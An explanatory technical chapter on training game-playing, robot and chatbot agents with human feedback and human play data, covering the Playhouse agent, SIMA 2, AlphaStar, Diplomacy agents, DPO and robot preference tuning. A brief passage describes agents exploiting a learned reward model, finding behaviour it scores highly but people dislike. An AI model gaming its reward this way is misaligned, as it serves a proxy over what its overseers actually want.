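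The competitions are good evidence that, in 2022, a small team with a few months and one graphics card was better off writing scripts, but they are weak evidence about what comparisons can do with more resources. The leaderboard ranks whole systems, so it can't separate the effect of the comparisons from the effect of the rest of an entry. No agent came close to the two humans.

### Marking progress and mistakes

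DeepMind tried human feedback on a much larger scale in the same year. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an agent to do what another player asks in a simulated house called the Playhouse. That player might say "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom" or ask how many chairs there are. No program can check the agent's response to every request a person might make.

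The researchers first trained an agent by behavioral cloning on recordings of pairs of people, in which one person gave instructions and the other carried them out. People then gave instructions to the trained agent. In some sessions, a second person watched the agent and took control when it failed.

Comparing clips from these sessions made little sense because each session had its own room, conversation and task. Instead, raters watched one recording at a time and marked moments of progress, such as picking up the duck, and moments of error, such as walking into the wrong room. They made about 5.1 million marks in 365,000 recordings of up to five minutes each. The recordings total around 30,000 hours, although raters could skip through them.

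Their reward model, which they call inter-temporal Bradley-Terry, compares two moments of the same recording. Let U(t) be the utility that the network assigns to everything that has happened up to time t. For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the loss depends on the marks in between:

- only progress marks: L = −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))
- only error marks: L = −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂))
- no marks: L = C · (U(t₂) − U(t₁))²

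The constant C sets the weight of the last case, and the software skips pairs with mixed marks. Suppose the utility is 0.5 before the agent picks up the duck and 1.7 afterwards. If a rater marked the pickup as progress, the model's probability for that judgement is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. The third line keeps the utility flat where nothing notable happens, so the model learns which moments mattered, information that a comparison of two whole clips does not provide.

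The agent's reward is the change in utility from one step to the next:

r(t) = U(t+1) − U(t).

These rewards add up to the utility at the end minus the utility at the start. If picking up the duck gives a reward of 1.2, dropping it gives −1.2, provided the utility returns to its old level. The agent therefore can't accumulate reward by repeatedly picking up the duck and dropping it.

A network trained to predict the marks themselves, and to hand them out as rewards, did significantly worse.

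People can't talk with an agent through millions of rounds of practice, so the software replayed recorded sessions. It rebuilt the room and repeated the first player's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The drawback is that a recording can't answer if the agent asks which ball is meant. The agent also kept training on the human recordings throughout.

### Results in the Playhouse

In live sessions, people judged the agent successful 89% of the time. Abramson and colleagues report this as 93% of the human players' rate in one part of the paper and 92% in another, which implies a human rate of about 96%. The agent was faster than one trained by imitation alone and succeeded significantly more often.

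More imitation training would not have closed the gap. On a test of placing one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates. Reinforcement learning on the learned reward then roughly doubled its success rate. A cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters also performed worse than the smaller agent trained with feedback.

For comparison, Abramson and colleagues trained another agent using rewards from programs that check six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. The agent did well on those tasks, but human raters scored it poorly on 162 situations taken from sessions in which people had tried to challenge an agent. The programmed rewards were correct for the six tasks but covered only requests that a programmer had thought of.

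They also tested how much repeated rounds of feedback could improve an agent on a single task, building towers. People asked the cloned agent for towers in 55,000 sessions, and the researchers used the marks from those sessions to train a new agent. They then used another 66,000 sessions with that agent to train a second. Each version was better than the one before, and the second new agent outscored human players. This matches the Atari finding about fresh feedback, but few projects could collect this much of it.

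The gains were larger for moving objects than for answering questions. Raters' marks may also make an agent short-sighted. Every mark counts the same, whether it concerns a dropped cup or the completion of the task. If people usually mark knocking something over as an error, the agent may hesitate to clear a table even when that is the only way to do what they asked.

### What newer game agents use instead

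Google DeepMind's current game-playing agent, SIMA 2, gets its training rewards mainly from programs. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Gemini model that sees the screen, takes instructions in ordinary language and operates the keyboard and mouse. The agent trains in the Playhouse and other research environments, and in commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim.

Human play still makes up most of the training data. Some participants play freely and then describe what they did. Others work in pairs, with one giving instructions before the other acts.

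The agent then trains by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can verify. Each task consists of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that detects success. Commercial games rarely reveal their internal state, so the functions used for testing in those games read messages on the screen or check pixel colours and key presses. Human participants suggested most of the training tasks after exploring a game from a random starting point.

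People also watch recordings, judge whether the player succeeded, and compare pairs of attempts at the same instruction. The SIMA Team uses these judgements to evaluate agents and to calibrate reward models. Where no program can detect an agent's success, five people rate each video.

SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as its predecessor in the games it trained on and comes close to experienced human players, though it lags behind them in combat and gathering resources. It uses a different base model and different data, and adds reinforcement learning, so the doubling doesn't show the effect of any single change. The human players were tested under the agent's time limits, some as short as three seconds, and people did better without them. The Decoder reports that SIMA 2 still struggles with long, multi-step tasks and can remember only a limited stretch of the past.

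The agent can learn previously unseen games without new human data. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini sets a task and estimates a reward for the attempt, and the agent's own experience then helps train its next version. InfoQ (2025) describes a growing bank of this experience. Gemini replaces both the person who gives the instructions and the rater who marks the recording.

Checks written in code, like Sony's style rewards for *Horizon Forbidden West*, suit goals that a program can detect, such as gathering wood. They would not have helped much with BASALT's waterfalls, where the hard part was getting a good view. A model like Gemini could compare two waterfalls, but its comparisons would still be a learned reward, and an agent that trains on them for long enough may find views that Gemini rates highly but people don't like. The frozen Atari reward models failed this way after one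 successful run, which is a good reason to keep showing people some of the agent's new attempts.

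## Learning from expert play in strategy games

Agents for strategy games are rewarded for winning. Human play is used only to train the starting policy and to keep the agent close to human behavior during later training, so these agents are examples of RLHF only in the broad sense of the term.

### Imitating StarCraft players

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of actions before anyone wins. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes AlphaStar, an agent first trained by behavioural cloning on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. A second round of cloning, on only 16,000 wins by much stronger players, raised the policy's win rate against the best built-in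 bot in the tests from 87% to 96%.

The policy also received a summary of the human's strategy in each game, which listed the first 20 units and buildings in order and everything the player had built or researched by the end. During reinforcement learning, the software often drew such a summary from a human game and gave the agent extra reward for following it. The reward for build order depended on how many changes would turn the agent's order into the human's.

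The extra reward helps with exploration. An agent that fights well with ground units will lose when it first tries aircraft, because it handles them clumsily. Training on wins alone would then discourage it from using aircraft long before it had learned to use them well. The extra reward keeps it practising. A KL penalty also discouraged the policy from moving far from the imitation policy.

An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle between strategies, since strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Vinyals and colleagues therefore built a league of almost 900 saved players. The main agents met difficult opponents more often, with a probability proportional to (1 − w)ᵖ, where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent. With p at 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time is chosen 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Exploiter agents trained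 to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. Many exploiters were regularly reset to the imitation policy, which kept bringing human play back into the league.

AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's online service, with limits on its speed and its view of the map. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. The imitation policy alone had been rated above 84%. Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so these ratings don't show whether a person could find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

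### What the human games contributed

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions with less human data. Their Elo ratings, on a scale where a bot that never acts has 0, were:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same with the penalty and the strategy summaries | 1,540 |

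Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's "Very Easy" bot, which had a rating of 418. Starting from the imitation policy made the agent much stronger, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points without the penalty for departing from human play, compared with 464 points with it. That 380-point difference corresponds to winning about 90% of games against the version trained without the penalty. The agent therefore needed to stay near human play while it improved, as well as start from it.

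These tests used one map, one pairing of races and a limited amount of training. Human data helped greatly with that amount of training, but an agent without it might have caught up eventually.

### Playing chess at a human level

Some agents are meant to play like a person of a given strength, for example as sparring partners. Maia, a chess engine by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, learned by cloning alone, with separate versions for different rating bands. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined three of these versions, each trained on about 10 million online games. The version for players rated 1900 to 1999 chose the same move as the human 53.2% of the time.

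Maia predicts human moves well, but it doesn't play at the same strength as the people it imitates. The weakest version seems to play better than they do, because imitation averages out individual players' odd mistakes. The strongest version is hundreds of rating points weaker than the players it imitates, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. Maia chooses moves without looking ahead, which is probably a bigger disadvantage against players who do.

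Jacob and colleagues added a search that simulates possible continuations. At each position, it explores the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1),

where Q(a) is the estimated result of move a, τ(a) is Maia's probability for it, N is the number of simulations so far from that position, and n(a) is the number that tried this move. A large c keeps the search close to Maia's choices, and a small c lets the estimated results dominate.

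With 50 simulations per move and a suitable c, move-prediction accuracy for players rated around 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. The gain was only 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100, which fits the idea that stronger players plan more deeply. In chess and Go, agents with some settings won over 90% of games against the plain imitation policy and still predicted human moves better. Jacob and colleagues didn't test these agents against people, so they didn't confirm that the stronger agents match the strength of the target players.

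### Planning near human play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack. Only one player can win outright, but players rarely do well without allies. Researchers often use a "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

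An agent for this game has to predict what the other six will do. Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, assumes that each player wants a good result but stays close to human habits. It gives each possible action a probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where τ is the anchor policy and Q is the action's estimated value. This is the same formula as for training under a KL penalty, but here it guides planning during the game.

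Suppose a player has three options. People support an ally 70% of the time, take an empty supply centre 25% of the time and attack the ally 5% of the time. The values of these options are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, respectively.

| Option | Anchor | Value | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the ally | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Take the empty centre | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Attack the ally | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

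With λ at 0.1, the empty centre becomes the most likely choice, although attacking has a higher value, because people so rarely attack.

The values themselves depend on what everyone else does, since an attack is worth less if the ally expects it. The planner therefore works in rounds:

1. The imitation policy proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. The planner samples an action for every player and uses a value network to estimate how well each alternative would have done against the others' choices.
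3. It updates the average value of each action, recalculates the probabilities with the formula, and returns to step 2.
4. After many rounds, it averages the probabilities and chooses its move from them.

With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it predicted human orders more accurately than planning without an anchor. Staying slightly closer to human play also made it stronger, at least against the six imitation policies in this test.

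### A tournament with 62 people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also used piKL during training. Its agent, Diplodocus, played against itself with piKL choosing the moves, and its value network learned to estimate how good a position is when strong but human-like players continue from it.

Diplodocus assigns a range of λ values to the other players because some stick to habit more than others. It chooses its own move with a very low λ, so it can model the others as behaving like humans and still play the best response.

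Each game in a 200-game tournament had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus trained with different λ ranges. The third, BRBot, had trained to do as well as possible against six imitation policies, and the fourth, DORA, had learned entirely from self-play, starting with random networks. Seven equally good players would each average a score of 14.3%.

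| Agent | Average score (± one standard error) | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The best-ranked human averaged 25% ± 6% over 13 games, so Diplodocus played at expert level but didn't clearly beat the best people. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is almost three standard errors, while the gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is less than one. The tournament is therefore good evidence for using human data, but weak evidence that an anchor is the best way to use it.

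Matches among agents give better evidence that anchoring to the human policy helps. In a mixed pool, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%. An agent that started from the human policy but trained without an anchor scored 15%, barely above DORA's 13%. As with AlphaStar, most of the benefit of human data depended on continuing to use it after the start of training.

Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with. They gave these judgements after training, so the agents learned from experts' moves but not from their opinions of strategy.

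### Negotiating in words

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Cicero, an agent that plays the full game, including the private negotiation before each turn. Its language model learned from 12.9 million messages in about 40,000 human games. A planner based on piKL chooses the moves, and the language model writes messages that fit them. Other programs filter out messages that are nonsensical or would give away too much.

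The conversation affects planning through the anchor policy. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw and begins to pull back. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place. The formula also accounts for whether a player would benefit from breaking a promise, so a promise alone doesn't determine the prediction.

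For its own move, Cicero picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log τ(a),

with λ at 0.003. An action that people choose a tenth as often therefore needs to be worth only about 0.007 more, so the anchor matters mainly when two actions are nearly equal.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players had not been told they were facing an AI in those games. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Turns lasted only five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped its occasional mistakes pass as human. No version without the anchor played in the league, so the results don't show how much the anchor contributed.

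### Whether self-play needs human data

The argument against using human data applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If such a game is balanced, there is a policy that won't lose on average against any opponent. Suitable self-play algorithms converge to that policy with enough computing power, so the agent doesn't need to know how people play. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero became superhuman at Go and chess through self-play.

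Progress was slower in games with hidden information, such as Stratego, where each player arranges 40 pieces whose types the opponent can't see. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which learned through self-play. DeepNash ranked third on the Gravon gaming platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but the best humans were still stronger.

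*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego agent trained from scratch. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. During the three-week series, Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games, while Ataraxos stayed the same. Training cost only a few thousand dollars.

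The theory assumes enough computing power, and human games mainly reduce the exploration an agent needs. AlphaStar's results therefore don't necessarily contradict it, although StarCraft is also a two-player game and the version trained without human data played very badly. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) shows that human games aren't needed in another real-time strategy game, in which players expand across a grid under fog and try to capture the opponent's base. An earlier agent learned by imitating expert games and used hand-designed rewards, and it reached the top 25 on the two-player leaderboard. The new agent used neither, came first in ten weekly rankings in a row and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

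Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent still needed help with exploration. A random policy almost never finds a distant base, so they began training with the bases two to six cells apart and gradually moved them further away. Generals.io is also much simpler than StarCraft, with fewer than 5,000 possible actions per turn. The result weakens the case that real-time strategy requires human data, but it doesn't show that StarCraft could be learned from scratch at a reasonable cost.

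### When the other players are partners

The guarantee for two-player games does not hold when success depends on cooperation. Suppose a delivery robot and a pedestrian meet on a narrow sidewalk. They score 1 if both keep right or both keep left, since they can then pass, and 0 if they block each other. Robots trained with each other may learn to keep left and always pass. In a city where people keep right, the same robots would block everyone they met, and the engineers could not have predicted this from the training scores.

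A human anchor can break the tie. If people keep right 90% of the time, keeping right is worth 0.9 and keeping left is worth 0.1. With λ = 1, piKL then keeps right with probability 0.95.

DORA is the best test of this argument because the same method succeeded in one version of Diplomacy and failed in another. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), DORA became superhuman at a two-player version without human data. In the seven-player game, it did poorly against six agents based on human play, but a single human-based agent also did extremely badly against six copies of DORA. These results would be expected if the two kinds of agent had learned different conventions. They are harder to explain if DORA did poorly simply because the larger game was too hard to learn from scratch.

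Self-play without human data has also reached superhuman level in six-player poker, which offers few opportunities to cooperate. The number of players alone therefore doesn't determine whether agents need human data to reach that level.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints to build up a shared display. Ataraxos set records in Hanabi through self-play, but those records don't show how well it would play with people, who may read its hints differently. The Diplodocus paper cites earlier studies in which self-play agents did poorly with human or human-like Hanabi partners.

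*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) addresses this with piKL3, which keeps imitation, reinforcement learning and search close to a policy learned from human games. In two large experiments with people, piKL3 did better than an agent trained as a best response to plain imitation, the same basic idea as BRBot. Human experts did surprisingly badly when paired with a varied group of strangers. A single policy learned from human games may therefore not suit every partner, and the paper suggests adapting it to each person over repeated games. However, learning the initial policy requires a large amount of human play, and a new partner can provide only a few games.

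## How this differs from preference tuning of language models

Chatbot developers adopted preference learning from work on simulated robots and Atari games and kept most of the method unchanged. But writing an answer is a simpler reinforcement learning problem than driving down a street, and several shortcuts that work for text depend on that simplicity.

### Tuning a chatbot

A language model is a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way to tune it:

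1. The model first learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text (pretraining).
2. It then trains on good examples of the answers that developers want. This is behavioural cloning under another name.
3. The tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
4. A reward model learns from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives a single number, r(x, y), to the whole answer y to prompt x.
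5. Reinforcement learning, usually PPO, trains the language model π to maximise

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref, the anchor policy, is a frozen copy of the model from step 2, and β sets the weight of the penalty. AlphaStar's training included a similar penalty, but its main reward was for winning the game, not a learned score. For a chatbot, the penalty keeps answers close to those on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the chatbot from settling on a few high-scoring answers.

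### Tuning without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in that paper, replaces steps 4 and 5 with one round of supervised training. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, now applied to whole answers:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The number Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it directly, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of just 20 tokens. But the formula also gives the reward in terms of the policy:

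r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. With y₁ as the chosen answer and y₂ as the rejected one, the loss is

L = −Σ log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] ).

Before training, π equals π_ref, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β at 1, the predicted probability rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

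In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO and was much simpler to run. However, DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry formula to describe people's choices, and the cancellation requires two answers to the same prompt. It also treats the whole answer as one decision, with nothing unpredictable along the way.

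### When the world replies

After a language model writes a token, the next situation is the old text plus that token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO therefore also works token by token. Each situation along the answer has its own normalising constant, but these cancel from one token to the next, leaving only the constant for the shared prompt.

The constants that cancel in the DPO loss for a single response no longer cancel when a robot navigates a street. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi et al., 2024) derives the loss for a model that works in several turns and receives a reply after each one. This loss has an extra term, which measures how much better or worse each reply turned out than the average reply would have been. When the model sends code to an interpreter, the term is zero because the same code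 always produces the same output. When a person replies, the term is usually not zero, and a loss that omits it no longer leads to the best policy.

The error can be large. In the earlier pushchair example, waiting earns 0 and rolling past earns 2, or −50 in the one case in ten that ends in a collision. A viewer who judges by total reward and compares a random clip of rolling with one of waiting prefers rolling 79% of the time, because nine rolling clips in ten show no collision. If the anchor policy rolls half the time and β is 1, DPO reproduces that figure, so the trained policy rolls with a probability of 0.79. But rolling earns −3.2 on average, so with the same anchor and β, the policy that maximises the penalised objective rolls with a probability of only 0.04, and collecting more comparisons would not close this gap.

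A separate reward model can avoid this error if it has learned from the comparisons how much worse a collision is. Contrastive Preference Learning can avoid it if people judge decisions rather than outcomes. Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the missing term with a value network, which brings back some of the complexity that DPO was meant to remove.

Robots also rarely get two attempts at the same situation, whereas a chatbot can answer the same prompt many times. For example, a gripper that has knocked over a cup can't return to the moment before. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason why DPO is hard to use on robots.

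### Longer runs and costlier mistakes

The standard procedure for tuning language models on preferences gives the learned reward only at the last token of an answer. DPO also scores the answer as a whole and, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes, leaves the credit for single tokens implicit. The lack of explicit credit for each step is a bigger problem for a robot making thousands of decisions during a ten-minute delivery than for a model writing a short answer, so agents often need a reward for each step.

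Generating another chatbot response takes a little computing time and damages nothing, whereas a robot has to make its attempts in real time, and some end in collisions. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) point out in *NORA-1.5* that collecting enough attempts requires either a fast, accurate simulator of the particular robot or a lot of robot hardware, and that both are often unavailable.

The starting policy matters more for robots and game-playing agents than for language models, because a KL penalty toward that policy rules out anything it never does. Language models are pretrained on so much text that a few samples usually include a decent answer. A delivery robot cloned from drivers who never pulled in behind a scooter may not do so in a thousand runs, so annotators would have no clip of that behavior to prefer.

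A person comparing two answers from a language model can see the prompt and the full text of both, but a clip of a robot may leave out events that explain its behavior. If a child ran out just before the clip began, the person may see only the robot braking hard and judge the braking a mistake. The difference is one of degree, since a reader can also miss a faulty line in a long program.

Robots and game agents have an advantage where success is measurable. A sensor can detect that a part is in its slot, and a game's rules determine who won. Language models share this advantage in some subjects. Xiong and colleagues derived their preferences for maths solutions just by checking final answers, and raised one seven-billion-parameter model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Politeness can't be checked this way, whether in a language model's answers or a robot's behaviour.

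| | Chatbot | Robot or game agent | Consequence for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an action | The token joins the text | People and objects react, partly by chance | DPO's loss can reward luck |
| Second attempt | Same prompt, as often as needed | Same situation rarely returns | True pairs are scarce |
| Reward | One per answer | Often needed for each step | Reward model must score steps, or raters must mark moments |
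| Trial runs | Cheap and harmless | Slow, sometimes destructive | Simulators, fixed datasets, supervised practice |
| Starting policy | Usually gives some good answers | May never show the desired behaviour | Demonstrations or takeovers must supply it |
| Judge | Reads everything | Watches a short video | Wrong cause may get the blame |
| Measured success | Maths answers, code tests | Wins, arrivals, parts in place | People need to judge only the rest |

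### Moving the whole procedure into a game

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), Jelley, Cao and colleagues at Microsoft Research applied every step of the chatbot training procedure to an agent that plays Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game in which two teams of four fight each other. Players start at one of four points on a small island and take about ten seconds to run to one of three jump pads, which throw them onto the main island. The researchers wanted the agent to always choose the same pad, a preference a game designer might have.

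In pretraining, a network learned to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded play. Its input was about the last three seconds of screen images, and its output was the buttons and joystick positions. It reached a jump pad in 56% of 1,000 test runs. Supervised tuning on 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad, raised this to 89%.

Pretraining helped even on such a simple task. A network of the same size that learned only from the 300 runs failed about 20% of the time, roughly twice as often as the pretrained one. Jelley and colleagues also noticed that the pretrained agent could turn round and try again if it missed a pad and hit the wall behind it. None of the 300 runs included this behaviour, and the agent without pretraining kept running into the wall.

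A program then compared recorded runs. It ranked runs that reached the chosen pad above runs that reached another pad, and ranked runs that reached no pad last. It broke ties in favour of the shorter run. Like many chatbot reward models, the reward model reused the tuned agent's network and added a few new layers on top. After training on about 100 comparisons, it correctly ordered more than 90% of the pairs from unseen runs. The program compared every pair of runs in a set, so 100 comparisons required only about 15 runs.

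Reward models that used a random encoding of the images were less reliable. For the right-hand pad, their accuracy fell to around 20%, far worse than guessing, as the number of comparisons grew, even though all the comparisons were correct. Most of the successful runs to that pad (84%) started from the same point. Jelley and colleagues suspect that these models learned to give higher rewards to short runs from that point, whichever pad the agent reached.

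Reinforcement learning gave each run a single reward at the end and adjusted only the last part of the network. The 9,600 practice runs took about a day because the game had to run in real time. A KL penalty proved unnecessary, probably because most of the network was frozen.

Training towards the left pad succeeded with every reward model, but training towards the right pad stalled at a success rate of about 40%, although the task looks equally hard. Half of all runs began at the two right-hand starting points, but only 1% of the tuned agent's successful runs to the right pad came from there. The agent therefore almost never earned the reward for reaching the pad from those points.

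The supervised tuning seems to have caused this by making the agent's behaviour less varied. When the researchers started from the earlier, untuned agent, the results for the two pads were more alike, but training was slower and the final success rate lower. To fix this, they added a step before reinforcement learning in which they trained the agent to imitate the 20% of recorded runs with the highest learned reward. The agent then learned to reach the right pad reliably with the same amount of practice.

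That final agent used a reward model trained on about 500,000 comparisons, which covered every possible pair among 1,000 runs. A person would need at least 8,500 well-chosen comparisons to rank those runs. Jelley and colleagues' estimate of under an hour of labelling applies to the smaller set of 100 comparisons.

The study is good evidence that the steps work together on tasks other than language, and its most useful finding is the stalled right pad. It is weaker evidence about human feedback, because no person compared any runs and a program could check the goal exactly. One reward per run may have been enough only because each run lasted ten seconds.

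### Preference tuning for robot models

Since 2025, robot researchers have applied the training methods used for chatbots to vision-language-action models such as Physical Intelligence's. Many of these models are built from language models and share their structure. Some represent movements as tokens, which creates a new problem because the usual loss ignores how far a wrong token is from the correct one. If the correct joint movement is number 120 on a scale of 256, number 121 would be almost as good and number 10 would be a disaster, but the loss treats both as equally wrong.

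Xia and colleagues' method deals with this and with the shortage of pairs. When an operator takes over, the software marks her corrections as desirable and the ten actions before the takeover as undesirable. Training uses a loss adapted from KTO, which needs no pairs, to raise the probability of desirable actions and lower that of undesirable ones, relative to a frozen copy of the model. The software also gives more weight to desirable actions that the model gets badly wrong, measured as a distance between movements, and to undesirable actions that it still nearly repeats.

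On four simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48%. DPO lowered it to 37%, but the researchers had to train it on artificial mistakes, which they made by adding random noise to the model's actions. Xia and colleagues also tested each model on a real arm that fits a square piece over a stick, with 20 trials in the normal setting and 20 in each of three altered ones. The original model succeeded in 25 of the 80 trials, the same model after cloning the takeovers in 22, and the preference-tuned model in 45.

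Operators' takeovers are human feedback, but much of the newer work builds preference pairs without human feedback. Hung and colleagues build theirs from predicted outcomes. Their model proposes several movements for the same camera image, and a second network predicts what the camera would see after each. A movement scores well if the predicted image resembles the goal and, with half the weight, if the movement resembles what the expert did. They then train the model on the resulting pairs with DPO, and report consistent gains in simulation and on a real robot. The robot never has to carry out the rejected movement, which avoids the problem of the knocked-over cup. But the predictions are noisy, and the comparison with the expert penalises other good ways of doing the task.

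*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to compare clips by how far the robot advances along an expert's demonstration. A clip that takes the robot from 30% to 50% of the way ranks above one that takes it from 80% to 85%. Since experts may work differently, the program measures each clip against several demonstrations and keeps the best score. On simulated manipulation tasks, the method outperformed further supervised training. It suits jobs with a clear order of steps, but a clip of a robot stopping for a pushchair would score poorly because the robot makes no progress.

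A model tuned on AI labels can score slightly higher than one tuned on human labels, but the gap may reflect the number of labels rather than their quality. *VL-DPO*, a 2026 paper on self-driving cars, tuned a driving model on preferences from a vision-language model and reports a score of 8.16 on a measure of human preference, compared with 8.01 for tuning on people's preferences. The AI supplied up to 11 comparisons per scene, while people supplied only three.

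### Language models that act in many steps

Language models have meanwhile become more like navigation and game-playing agents. A model that searches the web, runs programs and reads the results produces a trajectory rather than a single answer, and it writes only some of the text in that trajectory. Xiong and colleagues exclude the tools' output from the loss so that the model isn't rewarded or penalized for text it didn't write.

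Rewards for these trajectories are still crude. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a KL penalty, compares several attempts at a task, and assigns each attempt's final reward to every response in it. If an attempt fails because of a mistake after nine good steps, all ten steps get the same low reward. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies DPO to whole trajectories of tool use and describes this supervision as coarse.

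Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, address the constants that no longer cancel over several turns. They replace the usual penalty on action probabilities with one on how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. They also correct for length, since a successful trajectory may be much shorter than a failed one. These changes improved results on three sets of agent tasks, but they don't make actions reversible. For example, an agent that has emailed a customer can't unsend the message to find out how she would have answered a more polite one.

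## Testing the trained agent and diagnosing failures

Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four reasons an agent trained on people's comparisons can perform badly: the reward model doesn't fit the answers, the agent doesn't maximise the learned reward, people click on the wrong clip, or they want something other than the game's score. No single test separates these causes, so engineers need several tests.

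### From held-out comparisons to unfamiliar places

The easiest test is whether the reward model can predict answers it wasn't trained on. Engineers should set aside whole trajectories for this, because otherwise the model may have seen the same clips in other pairs. They also need to know the best possible result. If a judge picks the wrong clip at random 10% of the time, no model can predict more than 90% of her answers. Ties also raise the lowest possible loss. The best prediction for a tie is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69, so if half the pairs are ties, even a perfect reward model has an average loss of about 0.35. Ibarz and colleagues therefore compared each game's loss with this minimum, which is high in games where points are rare.

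The next test plots the learned reward against an independent measure, such as the hidden game score that Ibarz and colleagues used. If the two agreed perfectly, every stretch of play would fall on one straight line. In Qbert, the reward model trained on human answers did not capture small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its reward correlated well with the score over 1,000 steps. For a delivery robot, engineers could plot the learned reward for each encounter against the robot's smallest distance to a pedestrian. Some scatter is fine because manners involve more than distance, but a reward that rises as the robot gets closer is a warning sign.

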